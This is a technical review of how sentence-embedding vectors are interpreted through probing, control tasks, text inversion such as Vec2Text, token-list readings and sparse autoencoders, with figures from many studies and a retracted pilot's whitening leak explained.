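Where an automatic parser produced the labels, the ceiling is the share of labels that were correct in a check of 200 sentences. A probe that scores above the ceiling may be reproducing the parser's mistakes, or the ceiling may only be a rough estimate.

The averages do well on tense because the main verb's tense is also the most common tense in 95.2% of the test sentences, so a probe can succeed without information about which verb is the main one. The untrained network's result is more worrying. It matches the trained network on the odd word out, even though its weights are random and it only mixes fixed word vectors together. High accuracy is therefore evidence that an encoder learned something in training only if the probe does worse on an untrained copy.

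In the word-content task, the probe identified the word in only 17.5% of sentences when the network had been trained to reproduce its input. The vector probably still contained this information, and Conneau and colleagues suggest that it was stored in a form their probe couldn't easily read.

Across more than 40 encoders, accuracy on word content was the only probing result that correlated positively with performance on every practical task tested, including similarity ratings. Accuracy on sentence length correlated negatively with performance on most of them. This fits the finding that shared nouns dominate similarity scores, since a vector that records which words occur is enough for much of what the benchmarks test.

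### Locating information within the vector

In *Tracking linguistic information in transformer-based sentence embeddings through targeted sparsification*, Nastase and Merlo (2024) investigated where sentence vectors encode grammatical information. They took the first token's vector from Electra, a pretrained language model, and arranged its 768 numbers in a 32-by-24 grid. Their 4,004 training and test items came from artificial sentences with 14 patterns of singular or plural noun, prepositional and verb phrases. They trained a small network to compress each grid to five numbers and use those to produce the vector of a different sentence with the same pattern. The network picked out the right sentence with an F1 score, a measure of accuracy, of 0.997.

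They then restricted the network so that each patch of the grid could influence only one of the five numbers. The score fell only to 0.977. They traced the signal back and found that a few regions accounted for most of the differences between patterns. Much of the information was in the bottom two rows, which hold 48 of the 768 numbers. The restricted network also did nearly as well as the full one on puzzles that depend on semantic roles, such as who acts and what gets moved.

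The patterns are evidently easy to recover from a small part of this vector. But the sentences have very simple structures, the patches are coarse, and Electra was not trained as a sentence encoder. If an encoder's training objective is unaffected by rotations, training it again could spread the same information over different numbers in the vector, so a map of regions describes only the model it was made from.

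A year later, Nastase and Merlo (2025), in *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*, compared probe accuracy with cosine similarity. For each sentence, they took three vectors from the same model: the average of the token vectors, the first token's vector, and a random token's vector. They ran linear probes on 216 tasks covering grammar, meaning and reasoning. In Electra, the average and the first token's vector have a cosine similarity close to zero, but probes for grammar and meaning do about equally well on both. The random token's vector is very close to the average, but probes do much worse on it.

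They correctly conclude that cosine similarity doesn't measure how much information two vectors share, though the near-zero cosine is less surprising than it looks. Adding one large fixed vector to every first-token vector would completely change their cosines with the average but not a linear probe's accuracy, because the constant $b$ can cancel the shift. The four models in the study also had no contrastive training, and such training would have shaped their cosines.

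### Did the probe learn the task by itself?

The word-order result for averaged vectors illustrates the main objection to probing. A probe is itself trained, so with enough data it may succeed by learning the task or exploiting a confound, even if the vector encodes little of the property being tested.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring how much a probe can learn by memorising. They worked with the word vectors of ELMo, an older language model, and with part-of-speech tagging. For the control task they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "cat" might always count as a preposition. A probe can get these tags right in new sentences only by recognising the word and recalling its arbitrary tag. They defined selectivity as

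$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

A linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, giving it a selectivity (the difference between the two scores) of 26.0. An MLP scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. The MLP was about as accurate as the linear probe on real tags, but it could have achieved most of that accuracy by memorising.

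Limiting the probe helps. When Hewitt and Liang cut the MLP's intermediate units from 1,000 to 10, its accuracy on random tags fell to 80.6%, but it still tagged 97.2% of words correctly. Training on fewer sentences also helped with tagging. Dropout didn't help, though it was then the most popular way to restrain a probe. It randomly switches off parts of the probe during training.

Control tasks also have problems. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that looked the least selective by this measure, with 74.48% accuracy on random tags, although other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that random labels can't be present in the representation. A vector that identifies the word "cat" contains everything needed to look up its random tag, so accuracy on the control task depends partly on the vector, not only on the probe. Low selectivity therefore leaves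 open whether the vector encodes the property, as the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also concludes.

The idea is harder to apply to sentence embeddings because words recur in the test data, but sentences usually don't. A probe trained on randomly shuffled sentence labels therefore can't benefit from memorising them and should guess on new sentences. Kokot and Poelman (2025), in *Type and Complexity Signals in Multilingual Question Representations*, used shuffled labels when they probed mean-pooled vectors for the difference between yes/no questions and questions with words like "who". They calculated selectivity by dividing the probe's gain over the control by the control's accuracy. For English the probe scored 97.3%, and with a control at 50% the selectivity is $(97.3-50)/50 \approx 0.95$, which is the value they report. With the control fixed at chance, selectivity depends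 only on the probe's accuracy, so it adds no information.

Their other, more informative baseline was a set of ordinary classifiers trained on weighted counts of the word pieces in each question. In English, the probe beat the better of these classifiers by almost 14 points. In Arabic, which marks yes/no questions with a particle, a classifier using the counts reached 97.4%, while the best probe reached only 85.7%.

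A more useful control targets a suspected confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which internal states from a language model's written-out reasoning will correct its answer when it has to answer the same problem directly. Early states do so more often than late ones, so a probe might only detect position. The control shuffles labels among states at the same position, which preserves the relationship between position and label but removes any other information about the label. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control. For sentence embeddings, one could control for length by shuffling labels among sentences of equal length.

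Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, used a very simple probe with nothing to tune. It subtracts the average vector of ungrammatical sentences from the average vector of grammatical ones and classifies a new sentence by which way its vector points along that difference. They fitted the probe to examples from linguistics publications and tested it on 67 sets of sentences, each about a particular grammatical contrast. It clearly beat a probe with shuffled labels on 13.4% of the sets for the weakest of 25 language models and on 94.0% for the strongest.

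Grammatical sentences also tend to be more probable, so the probe might detect probability rather than grammaticality. Li and Kim therefore trained it on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. A probe for probability would have failed after this training, but accuracy fell by at most 3.19 percentage points in any model. Li and Kim tested language models, using the vector of each sentence's last token. Encoders such as Harrier also use the last token's vector, but contrastive training may have changed what it contains. For trained encoders, Tehenan and colleagues found that linear probes on token vectors before pooling recover parts of speech almost as well as non-linear probes do.

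Information theory makes the objection sharper. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) treats probing as an estimate of the mutual information between a vector and a property, meaning how much the vector reduces uncertainty about the property. Processing a sentence $S$ can't add information about a property $T$, so

$$I(T; e(S)) \le I(T; S).$$

If an encoder gives every sentence a different vector, the vector contains exactly as much information about tense as the sentence does, measured as mutual information, however badly the encoder arranges it. Limiting the probe's power then makes no sense, because a better probe always gives a better estimate of that information. Researchers must therefore want to know how easy the information is to extract. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) measures what a learner can extract from limited data.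 By that measure, an encoder can make information more available than it was in the raw text.

Voita and Titov's *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) provides a practical way to measure ease of extraction. As *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the online version, the probe predicts the labels one after another and learns from each one before it predicts the next. The total cost in bits is

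$$L = -\sum_{t} \log_2 p(y_t \mid e_t, \theta_{t-1}),$$

where $\theta_{t-1}$ stands for the probe's parameters after the first $t-1$ labels. Suppose probes on two encoders both end up 95% accurate on 1,000 balanced yes/no labels. The first needs 50 examples to get there and the second needs 800. If a label costs 1 bit before that point and about 0.29 bits afterwards, the totals are roughly 322 and 857 bits. Accuracy alone would rate the encoders as equal.

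### Counting propositions

Sentence length is a confound for almost any quantity that grows with it. Li, Wu and Cui (2026), in *Verifiable but Not Predictable*, studied one of the hardest cases, the number of propositions in a sentence. A proposition is a minimal self-contained unit of meaning, so "The old bridge, built in 1890, collapsed" contains at least two. Developers now use language models to split documents into propositions for search and fact-checking, and an expected proposition count would help them notice when a model splits too much or too little.

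Li and colleagues used 6,093 sentences from English Wikipedia, each of which three people had divided into propositions. They trained linear probes on 5,062 of the embeddings and tested them on 539. They compared the probes with three counts taken directly from the text: the number of tokens, CPIDR (a psycholinguistic measure based on parts of speech), and the number of predicates.

They measured each predictor by its rank correlation with the human counts and by a partial correlation, which removes from both the predictions and the counts whatever the number of tokens can explain. They also took 2,341 pairs of test sentences with the same number of tokens but different human counts, and checked how often the predictor put the two in the right order.

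| Predictor | Correlation | Length controlled | Equal-length pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on MiniLM (2021) | 0.827 | 0.490 | 69.8% |
| Probe on Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 0.789 | 0.455 | 71.0% |
| Probe on Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 0.768 | 0.399 | 66.9% |
| Number of tokens | 0.810 | −0.042 | cannot order them |
| CPIDR | 0.659 | −0.179 | 41.6% |
| Number of predicates | 0.570 | −0.064 | 48.3% |

Reported alone, the probes' correlations of 0.768 to 0.827 would look like strong evidence that embeddings encode propositions, but token count has a higher correlation than two of the three probes. After controlling for length, only the probes retain a signal.

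The equal-length pairs are the most convincing evidence because they rule out length without assuming how it affects the number of propositions. They don't rule out other surface clues, such as commas or conjunctions, which may also be more common in sentences with more propositions. The signal is also modest, since the probes still get about three in ten pairs wrong.

The annotators also disagreed with each other. Their counts differed by 2.03 on average and correlated at 0.735, while the probes missed the reference count by 1.36 to 1.53. Li and colleagues sensibly don't claim that the probes are better than people, because predicting one checked reference is easier than predicting another annotator's noisy count.

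The probes undercount propositions in the longest tenth of the sentences, those with 48 to 98 tokens, by 1.5 to 2.3 on average. They also undercount in sentences with eleven or more propositions, predicting only 9.1 to 9.5 on average. The encoder's size and age matter little, as the 22-million-parameter MiniLM does about as well as a 4-billion-parameter model from 2025.

Li and colleagues also tested whether a model can check that a given proposition belongs to a sentence. An entailment model, which reads two texts together and judges whether one follows from the other, got 92.8% of 4,567 cases right. Many of its mistakes involved statements such as "Timothée Chalamet is an actor", paired with a sentence that calls him only "he". The statement is true and the document supports it, but the sentence alone doesn't identify him.

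Cosine similarity was between 0.68 and 0.71 whether or not the proposition belonged to the sentence, so it did not help tell the two cases apart. This comparison used only 48 sentences, which makes it much weaker evidence than the entailment result. It also tested only the cosine, and a probe that receives both vectors, like the one Adi and colleagues used for single words, might still succeed.

### A pilot study with plausible false results

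The 48 sentences came from a pilot study whose probing results Li and colleagues later retracted. They had standardised every dimension of the embeddings and removed the correlations between dimensions. This is called whitening, and it is a common remedy for embeddings that lie in a narrow cone. The researchers then trained the probe on 47 sentences, predicted the count for the remaining one, and repeated this for each sentence.

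An error in the whitening step led to two false conclusions, that a modern encoder did much better than the 2021 encoder and that whitening was necessary. The step had used all 48 sentences, including the one the probe was supposed to predict, and there were far fewer sentences than dimensions. With length controlled, the modern encoder reached a correlation of 0.58 with whitening and 0.44 without it, while the 2021 encoder reached only 0.14.

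A simplified case with three sentences shows how the answer can leak. Suppose the sentences have 2, 3 and 7 propositions. Subtracting the mean of 4 gives −2, −1 and 3. Subtracting the mean embedding of all three sentences gives vectors $z_1, z_2, z_3$ that add up to zero, so $z_3 = -z_1 - z_2$. With enough dimensions, a linear probe can fit the first two sentences exactly, so that $w \cdot z_1 = -2$ and $w \cdot z_2 = -1$. For the third it then has to output

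$$w \cdot z_3 = -(w \cdot z_1) - (w \cdot z_2) = 3,$$

which is exactly right, whatever the sentences mean. The leak in the pilot was less complete, but Li and colleagues describe the same effect, with predictions for the held-out sentence that approach its true label.

Whitening such a small sample also erases the differences in similarity between pairs of embeddings. If 48 vectors have more than 48 dimensions, full whitening normally gives every pair the same cosine, −1/47. This casts doubt on another result from the same 48 sentences. Li and colleagues tried to rebuild each sentence's embedding as a weighted sum of its propositions' embeddings, and report that 0.94 of its length remained unexplained for MiniLM and 0.9999 for Qwen3. But if a sentence has a cosine of 0.7 with even one of its propositions, at most $\sqrt{1-0.7^2} \approx 0.71$ of the length can remain unexplained. The reported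 values can't describe the same raw embeddings as the cosines, and whitening may well have produced them.

The pilot's conclusions reversed with the larger data set and whitening computed only from the training sentences. The 2021 encoder did as well as the modern ones. Whitening barely changed the 2021 encoder's results and lowered the partial correlation of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model by 0.11. A run with shuffled counts could have exposed the leak at the start, because the probe in the three-sentence example predicts the third count perfectly however the counts 2, 3 and 7 are assigned to the sentences.

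## Can the vector be turned back into words?

A probe can only test for a property that the researcher chose in advance. Decoding is more open-ended, because a program tries to reconstruct the original text from the embedding alone. If it succeeds, the embedding must contain enough information to distinguish that text from the alternatives. Privacy concerns motivate much of this work, because companies store embeddings with outside database services, assuming that nobody can read them.

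An embedding has enough room for a short text. Specifying 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 takes about $32 \times 15 = 480$ bits, while 768 numbers of 32 bits each hold 24,576 bits. But contrastive training doesn't require the encoder to preserve exact wording, so researchers have to test whether the wording can be recovered.

### Guess, re-embed, correct

Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, treat decoding as a search for the text whose embedding lies closest to the target vector $e$:

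$$\hat{x} = \arg\max_{x} \cos(\phi(x), e),$$

where $\phi$ is the encoder. Nobody can try every possible text, so their method, Vec2Text, improves a guess step by step. One language model writes a first guess from the vector alone, and Vec2Text runs that guess through the encoder. A second model receives the target vector, the guess's vector, the difference between them and the words of the guess, and writes a corrected version. Vec2Text then embeds the new version and repeats the process. It needs to run the encoder but not to see inside it.

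In one example, the original sentence describes Nabo Gass, a German painter and glass artist born on 25 August 1954 in Ebingen. The first guess has the right name but describes an artist born on 11 August 1974 in Erlangen, and its cosine with the target is 0.85. The second has the right profession and year but the wrong day and town, and scores 0.99. The third corrects both, is missing only a comma, and also scores 0.99. The fourth is exact. The vector therefore contained enough information to distinguish the right birthday and town from the wrong ones, although correcting them left the cosine unchanged to two decimal places.

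On 32-token Wikipedia passages embedded with GTR, Vec2Text's first guess was never exactly right. After fifty rounds of correction, it recovered 40.6% of the passages exactly. When it also kept several candidate texts in each round and continued with those closest to the target, it recovered 92%.

These recoveries can't come only from the decoder's knowledge of likely text. Starting from random tokens, Vec2Text recovered 50.0% of passages after 20 rounds, close to the 51.6% it recovered when it started from its own first guess. A version that never re-embedded its guesses recovered only 4.2% after 50 rounds, compared with 52.0% for the version that did. Morris and colleagues also decoded hospital notes containing invented patient names and recovered 89% of the full names, though a decoder has little chance of guessing an invented surname from the rest of a note.

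### Text length and subject

Seputis and Langerak (2025), in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, repeated the main experiment with the released decoder and got 94.0% exact matches. They also confirmed that longer texts are much harder to recover. They recovered 8.1% of passages of about 81 tokens embedded with OpenAI's older ada-002 model, compared with 8.0% in the original study.

A low recovery rate may reflect the decoder more than the vector. For ada-002 embeddings of passages cut to 32 tokens, Morris and colleagues reached a recovery rate of 60.9% with a decoder trained on texts of that length. Seputis and Langerak had access only to the decoder trained on texts of up to 128 tokens, and their recovery rate was 4.8%.

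The next table shows how the longer-text decoder, trained on MS MARCO, performs on other collections. BLEU measures how many short word sequences the output shares with the original, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Texts | Average tokens | BLEU, original study | BLEU, reproduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quora questions | 15.7 | 95.5 | 95.1 |
| MS MARCO web passages | 72.1 | 59.6 | 58.1 |
| Climate-Fever | 73.4 | 44.9 | 54.8 |
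| Natural Questions | 94.7 | 32.7 | 14.7 |
| BioASQ (biomedical) | 127.4 | 22.8 | 8.6 |
| TREC-News | 128.0 | 14.5 | 7.9 |

The Quora result shows that shortness alone doesn't make a text hard for this decoder to reconstruct. The 32-token passages may have been harder because many of them break off mid-sentence. Seputis and Langerak suspect that the differences between the two studies' results come from different decoder versions and sample sizes.

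The collections differ in both length and subject, so the table can't separate the two effects. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, compared subjects using only texts of 60 to 80 characters. They trained Vec2Text decoders for two commercial encoders and GTR, and allowed at most five corrections, keeping only one candidate at each step. The table shows the percentage of exact matches, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces.

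| Texts | GTR | OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | Mistral mistral-embed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 14.8 | 47.4 | 31.6 |
| General instructions | 11.1 | 24.5 | 18.5 |
| The same instructions, paraphrased | 8.1 | 19.8 | 12.6 |
| Wikipedia | 9.0 | 14.4 | 9.9 |
| Short code snippets | 6.0 | 9.8 | 7.0 |

These figures aren't comparable with the 92% for GTR because the search was much shorter. The differences between subjects are also hard to interpret. Health questions often follow set patterns such as "What are the symptoms of…", which a decoder can complete without much help from the vector. The results for paraphrases fit this explanation, since paraphrases keep the intended meaning but use less familiar wording. Elaasar and Lopes did not test how much the decoder still gets right when given another text's vector, which would measure this effect.

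### Retrieval needs less than decoding

Small changes to a vector can ruin decoding while barely affecting search. When Morris and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every number in GTR's embeddings, retrieval quality fell by about 2%, but BLEU fell by 87%. When Seputis and Langerak rounded embeddings to 8-bit numbers, BLEU on ArguAna, a collection of arguments, dropped from 59.1 to 19.0, while the retrieval score stayed at 0.281. Search evidently doesn't depend on most of the small differences that Vec2Text uses to recover exact wording.

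The noisy vector still carries information about the wording. Two embeddings of length 1 with a cosine of 0.99 are $\sqrt{2 - 2 \times 0.99} \approx 0.14$ apart. Noise would have to move one of them 0.07 toward the other, which is seven standard deviations, before it was closer to the wrong one. An ideal decoder choosing between these two texts would therefore almost never make a mistake. Vec2Text probably fails because it was trained only on clean vectors, a limitation that Morris and colleagues mention. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) describes a decoder for noisy vectors, with one component that removes the noise and others that learn to write text from the cleaned vectors.

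### Asking a language model about a vector

Vec2Text can only try to reproduce a text, but an embedding language model can also summarise it, compare it with another, or describe a vector that no text produced. Tennenholtz, Chow and colleagues introduced the method in *Demystifying Embedding Spaces using Large Language Models* (2023), using embeddings of films. A small network called an adapter converts the embedding into the kind of vector that a language model uses for a token. A prompt can then contain an embedding in place of a word, as in "Summarise the film [vector]". They trained their model on 24 such tasks without giving it the film's title.

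Ondov, Chang and colleagues applied this to summaries of clinical trials in *ctELM* (2026). Their adapter connects the encoder bge-large to the language model Llama 3.1 8B. They used about 190,000 published abstracts to train the combined model on five tasks: writing out the abstract, writing one section of it, summarising it in plain language, listing what two trials have in common, and listing how they differ.

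In the first of several checks, they compared the embeddings of the generated abstracts with those of the originals. The average cosine similarity was 0.86 to 0.87 for the models trained on the most data, compared with 0.82 for the best version of Vec2Text. But this check can't detect errors that barely change the embedding. In one case, "daily interruption of sedation" became "daily sedation", which is nearly the opposite treatment.

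Next, they averaged the embeddings of two trials and had ctELM write an abstract for the result. Two medically trained members of the team saw each generated abstract beside a real one and mistook the generated one for the real one in 44% of 50 pairs, where guessing would give 50%. This is good evidence that the abstracts are plausible, but it can't show that they are faithful, because an averaged vector has no original text to compare with.

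The third check involved editing vectors. Ondov and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate trials on men from trials on women, then added different amounts of the classifier's direction to existing embeddings. The sex of the participants in the generated abstracts changed accordingly. Moving along a second direction changed their age, from children to older adults. The output therefore depends on the vector in a fairly orderly way.

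A language model also graded the abstracts from 0 to 1. ctELM scored 0.92 for fluency but only 0.34 for describing the same trial as the original. Vec2Text scored 0.29 and 0.26, respectively. A manual review found that ctELM had changed the number of patients from 463 to 1,000 and replaced the anti-nausea drug tropisetron with the related granisetron.

### What the decoder adds

Errors like these are easy to explain if a decoder combines the vector with its own expectations about text. By Bayes' rule,

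$$P(x \mid e) \propto P(e \mid x)\,P(x),$$

where $P(x)$ is how likely the text is before anyone looks at the vector. Suppose a vector fits both drugs equally well, and granisetron appears in four times as many abstracts. A decoder that always writes "granisetron" will be right in 80% of these cases, although the vector contributed nothing to the choice. Correct details can thus come from the decoder as easily as wrong ones.

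Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, measured this problem for methods that describe the internal vectors of language models. With Llama 3, the better method used the vectors to answer 64% of questions correctly, on facts such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. The same language model also got 64% when it received only the original text. In a further test, the describing model contained facts that the other model lacked, and it often used them in its answers. These experiments did not use sentence embeddings, but an embedding language model could make the same mistake, for example by naming a novel's author who isn't mentioned in the embedded text.

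Some newer methods separate the language model's contribution from the vector's more clearly. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes one called Zero2Text, in which a language model proposes candidate sentences and the method uses the vector to score them. The fluent wording then comes from the language model, and the vector provides evidence only for choosing among the candidates.

Decoding could help explain why encoders give nearly the same score to sentences with swapped roles. If a decoder could reliably recover both "dog bites man" and "man bites dog", the vectors would contain the roles, and cosine similarity would give them little weight. High recovery rates on ordinary text don't show that the vectors contain roles, because a decoder that recovers only the three words could put them in the usual order and normally be right. The test has to include sentences in which the unlikely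 participant acts.

Even recovering the text perfectly wouldn't show how an embedding arranges its information. Similarly, anyone with the key can recover an encrypted message, even though two similar messages may have completely different encryptions. Vec2Text uses two large networks and runs the encoder repeatedly, so it may recover a property that doesn't correspond to any simple direction in the embedding space.

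### Reading a vector as a list of words

A simpler method needs no newly trained decoder and produces weighted words instead of sentences. BERT learned language by predicting hidden words, using a final component that converts a token vector $h$ into a probability for every word piece $i$ in its vocabulary:

$$P(i \mid h) = \frac{e^{v_i \cdot g(h)}}{\sum_j e^{v_j \cdot g(h)}},$$

where $v_i$ is the fixed vector of word piece $i$ and $g$ is a small learned function. Ram, Bezalel and colleagues (2022), in *What Are You Token About?*, fed this component the embeddings of DPR, a retriever that other researchers had made from BERT by contrastive training. Some developers train encoders to have one dimension per word, but DPR's contrastive training didn't use the word-prediction component at all.

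The resulting lists are surprisingly readable. For a question about how many judges serve on the Supreme Court, the list includes "justices" and even the answer, "nine". Ram and colleagues looked at the words that a question shares with the passage answering it. On average, 63% of these shared words appeared among the question's top 20 words and 53% among the passage's. For BERT before contrastive training, the figures were 16% and 8%. Words in a passage ranked far higher if they also occurred in the question, so the passage vector seems to emphasise what people are likely to ask about.

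The lists also help explain some failed searches. DPR missed a passage stating where Michael Jack was born, and "michael" ranked low in the passage's list even though it was in the title. Across many questions, searches failed more often when words were missing in this way. Ram and colleagues then added a weighted sum of word vectors to each embedding to restore the missing words. On questions about particular entities, the share with a correct passage in the top 20 results rose from 49.7% to 65.4%.

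This is better evidence than a readable list alone because it measures how changing the vector affects search. But adding word information might help a retriever even if the lists were a poor guide to how it works. In a comparison on development data, vectors chosen to produce the right word in the list raised the result from 50.4% to 65.2%, while BERT's ordinary word vectors raised it to 61.8%. Most of the gain therefore didn't depend on choosing vectors to fit the lists.

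Nie, Zhang and Wu (2024), in *A Text is Worth Several Tokens*, found similar lists for eight encoders built on larger language models. They took the dot product of each embedding with the language model's output vector for every token and kept the highest-scoring tokens. "What diseases are parrots prone to?" gives tokens such as "disease", "birds" and "suscept". Before being trained for embeddings, the same language models mostly give words like "and" and "the". Much of the difference lies along one dominant direction. In the paper's examples, shifting the original models' vectors along it was enough to produce meaningful words.

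To test how much of the search quality these words account for, they represented each document by its top 1,000 to 3,000 tokens and added the top tokens from the query's vector to the query's own words. This preserved about 80% of the original retrieval quality. For the encoder LLM2Vec, the score on the scientific collection SciFact fell from 0.789 to 0.669, only slightly above the 0.665 that BM25 achieves by matching words. The token lists are more convincing on ArguAna, where they score 0.481, compared with 0.315 for BM25 and 0.575 for the full embedding.

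The top words can also exaggerate differences between vectors. Nie and colleagues compared two sentences, one from someone who enjoyed a film and one from someone who didn't. The top words for both were about films, and the cosine similarity of their vectors was 0.821. When they added an instruction to classify emotions, the top words included "joy" for one sentence and "sad" for the other, but the cosine similarity fell only to 0.814.

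Whether a list is readable depends on how well the embedding lines up with the language model's word vectors. Contrastive training doesn't protect this alignment, since rotating all the embeddings together would turn the lists into nonsense without changing any cosine similarity. Nie and colleagues found no readable lists for many smaller encoders, including SimCSE and E5. These encoders' vectors may still contain as much information about words, since a different linear map might recover it.

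## Can the vector be split into separate, nameable features?

A word list can describe an embedding only in the vocabulary of the language model behind the encoder. Another approach learns thousands of directions in the embedding space from the embeddings themselves. Each direction, called a feature, is meant to stand for one describable property of texts, such as being about kidney stones or containing a quotation. The approach then describes an embedding as a short weighted list of features.

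### More features than dimensions

In a space with 768 dimensions, at most 768 directions can be at right angles to one another, but texts differ in far more than 768 ways. According to the superposition hypothesis, neural networks represent more features than they have dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap. This can work because most features are absent from most texts. For example, a passage about kidney stones usually has nothing to do with tennis or tax law.

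For example, three features can share two dimensions if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

$$w_{\text{sport}} = (1, 0), \qquad w_{\text{law}} = (-0.5, 0.87), \qquad w_{\text{music}} = (-0.5, -0.87).$$

A text with only one of these properties has a vector along one of the three directions, so anyone who knows the directions can tell which property it has. The first number alone isn't enough to identify the property, because it is negative for both law and music. If a text has all three properties equally, the directions cancel out and the vector is zero. Superposition therefore works only if each text has few features.

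A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to find such directions. It receives an embedding $e$ and has to rebuild it from a few features:

$$z = \text{TopK}\big(\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(e - b))\big), \qquad \hat{e} = b + \sum_j z_j\, w_j.$$

The encoder half of the SAE subtracts a learned vector $b$ and multiplies the result by a matrix, which gives one number per feature. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The top-k step keeps the $k$ largest numbers, called activations, and sets the rest to zero. The decoder half multiplies each remaining activation $z_j$ by its feature's direction $w_j$, adds up the results and adds $b$ back. Training adjusts all the parameters to minimise the average reconstruction error over a large collection of embeddings:

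$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert e - \hat{e} \rVert^2.$$

Suppose $b$ is zero, $k$ is 1, and the encoder takes the dot product of the embedding with each of the three directions above. For the embedding $(0.9, 0.1)$, the results are 0.9 for sport, −0.36 for law and −0.54 for music. The encoder keeps only the largest value, sport, so the reconstruction is $(0.9, 0)$ and the squared error is 0.01.

Instead of a top-k step, older SAEs had a loss that included a penalty on the sum of the activations. This pushed activations to zero but also made the surviving ones too small. Many current versions add a second loss term that revives "dead" features, those that never become active.

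The training data contain no labels, so nothing guarantees that a feature means anything to a person. Researchers hope that properties people can name are also efficient components for reconstructing embeddings.

### The first sparse autoencoders for text embeddings

*Learning and Evaluating Sparse Interpretable Sentence Embeddings* (2018) described 500-dimensional sentence vectors with 2,000 sparse features. In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), O'Neill, Wu and colleagues were among the first to apply sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to embeddings from large language models. SAEs for language models are usually applied to the vectors of individual tokens, as *Latent Terms* (2026) notes, but O'Neill and colleagues applied them to a single embedding of each document. They embedded about 272,000 astrophysics abstracts and 153,000 machine-learning abstracts with OpenAI's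 text-embedding-3-small and trained separate SAEs for the two fields. The SAEs they studied most closely had 3,072 to 9,216 features, with 16 to 64 active per abstract.

Language models then labeled the features and tested the labels. For each feature, GPT-4o read the five abstracts that activated it most, along with some that didn't activate it, and wrote a label for what the first group had in common. GPT-4o-mini was given only the label and six new abstracts, three that activated the feature and three that didn't. For each abstract, it gave a confidence between −1 and 1 that the feature would be active. The correlation between these predictions and the correct answers measures how well the label describes the feature.

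The median correlation was between 0.85 and 0.98 for astrophysics and between 0.65 and 0.71 for machine learning. It was higher for SAEs with fewer features, probably because these learn broader topics, which are easier to name. A label that is too broad can pass this test, because the three inactive abstracts are chosen at random and may have little in common with the active ones. A high correlation also doesn't show that the encoder learned the features in training, so *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) recommends comparisons with untrained networks.

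O'Neill and colleagues also changed search queries by editing their features. For 50 real queries in each field, they switched off one of the query's active features, turned up an unrelated one, and searched again. A language model then compared the old and new results and tried to pick out the changed features from five options. When the edited query still had a cosine similarity of 0.75 with the original, the language model was about 20% more accurate than when another language model had rewritten the query in words. This is evidence that the labels describe how the features affect a search, though the experiment used only features with very good labels.

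### How much does a short list preserve?

Park, Kim and Ko (2025), in *Decoding Dense Embeddings*, measured how well search works after an SAE has rebuilt the embeddings, which O'Neill and colleagues didn't do. They used SimLM, a single-vector retriever with 768-dimensional embeddings. They trained SAEs with 24,576 features on about 8.8 million web passages and half a million queries from MS MARCO, then repeated the searches with the reconstructions in place of the original embeddings.

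Their main measure, MRR@10, is the average score over all queries, where a query scores 1 if its first relevant passage ranks first in the results, 1/2 if it ranks second, and so on down to 1/10. They also used an intruder test to check whether the features have clear meanings. GPT-4.1 mini saw the nine passages that activated a feature most, plus one random passage that didn't activate it, and had to identify the random one. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.1.

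| Active features per text | Reconstruction error | MRR@10 | Intruder test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original embeddings | 0 | 0.411 | – |
| 32 | 0.190 | 0.328 | 0.859 |
| 48 | 0.164 | 0.338 | 0.829 |
| 64 | 0.146 | 0.347 | 0.808 |
| 128 | 0.107 | 0.371 | 0.764 |

An error of 1 would mean the SAE did no better than always returning the average embedding. With 32 active features, the reconstructions keep 80% of the original MRR@10, and with 128 they keep 90%. The features become harder to interpret as reconstruction improves, so an explanation with 32 features is easier to read, but it describes a noticeably worse retriever than SimLM.

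Park and colleagues also compared the complete rankings before and after reconstruction and found correlations of 0.93 to 0.96. Even with correlations this high, the top ten results can be wrong, because nearly all of the 8.8 million passages are irrelevant to any given query and the measure mostly reflects how well their order is preserved.

Results also vary between retrievers. On two smaller sets of test queries, 32 features preserved 83% and 84% of SimLM's nDCG@10, but only 77% and 71% of GTR's.

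The features are still much easier to interpret than the original coordinates. When Park and colleagues ran the intruder test on SimLM's 768 coordinates, accuracy was only 0.46. This fits the earlier point that a contrastive objective doesn't give individual coordinates a meaning.

### Can people use the descriptions?

Next, Park and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini describe each feature in at most eight words, and gave the descriptions to six graduate students in machine learning. In the first task, the students saw the features of one passage and had to pick that passage out of ten. They were right in 94.3% of 600 cases.

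The nine other passages were chosen at random, which makes the task fairly easy. For example, one test passage lists incomes and prices in the 1960s, and its strongest feature is "Historical financial and social benchmarks 1960". Few random web passages would fit that description. The experiment shows that the descriptions convey a passage's topic, but not that they could distinguish this passage from nine others about prices in the 1960s.

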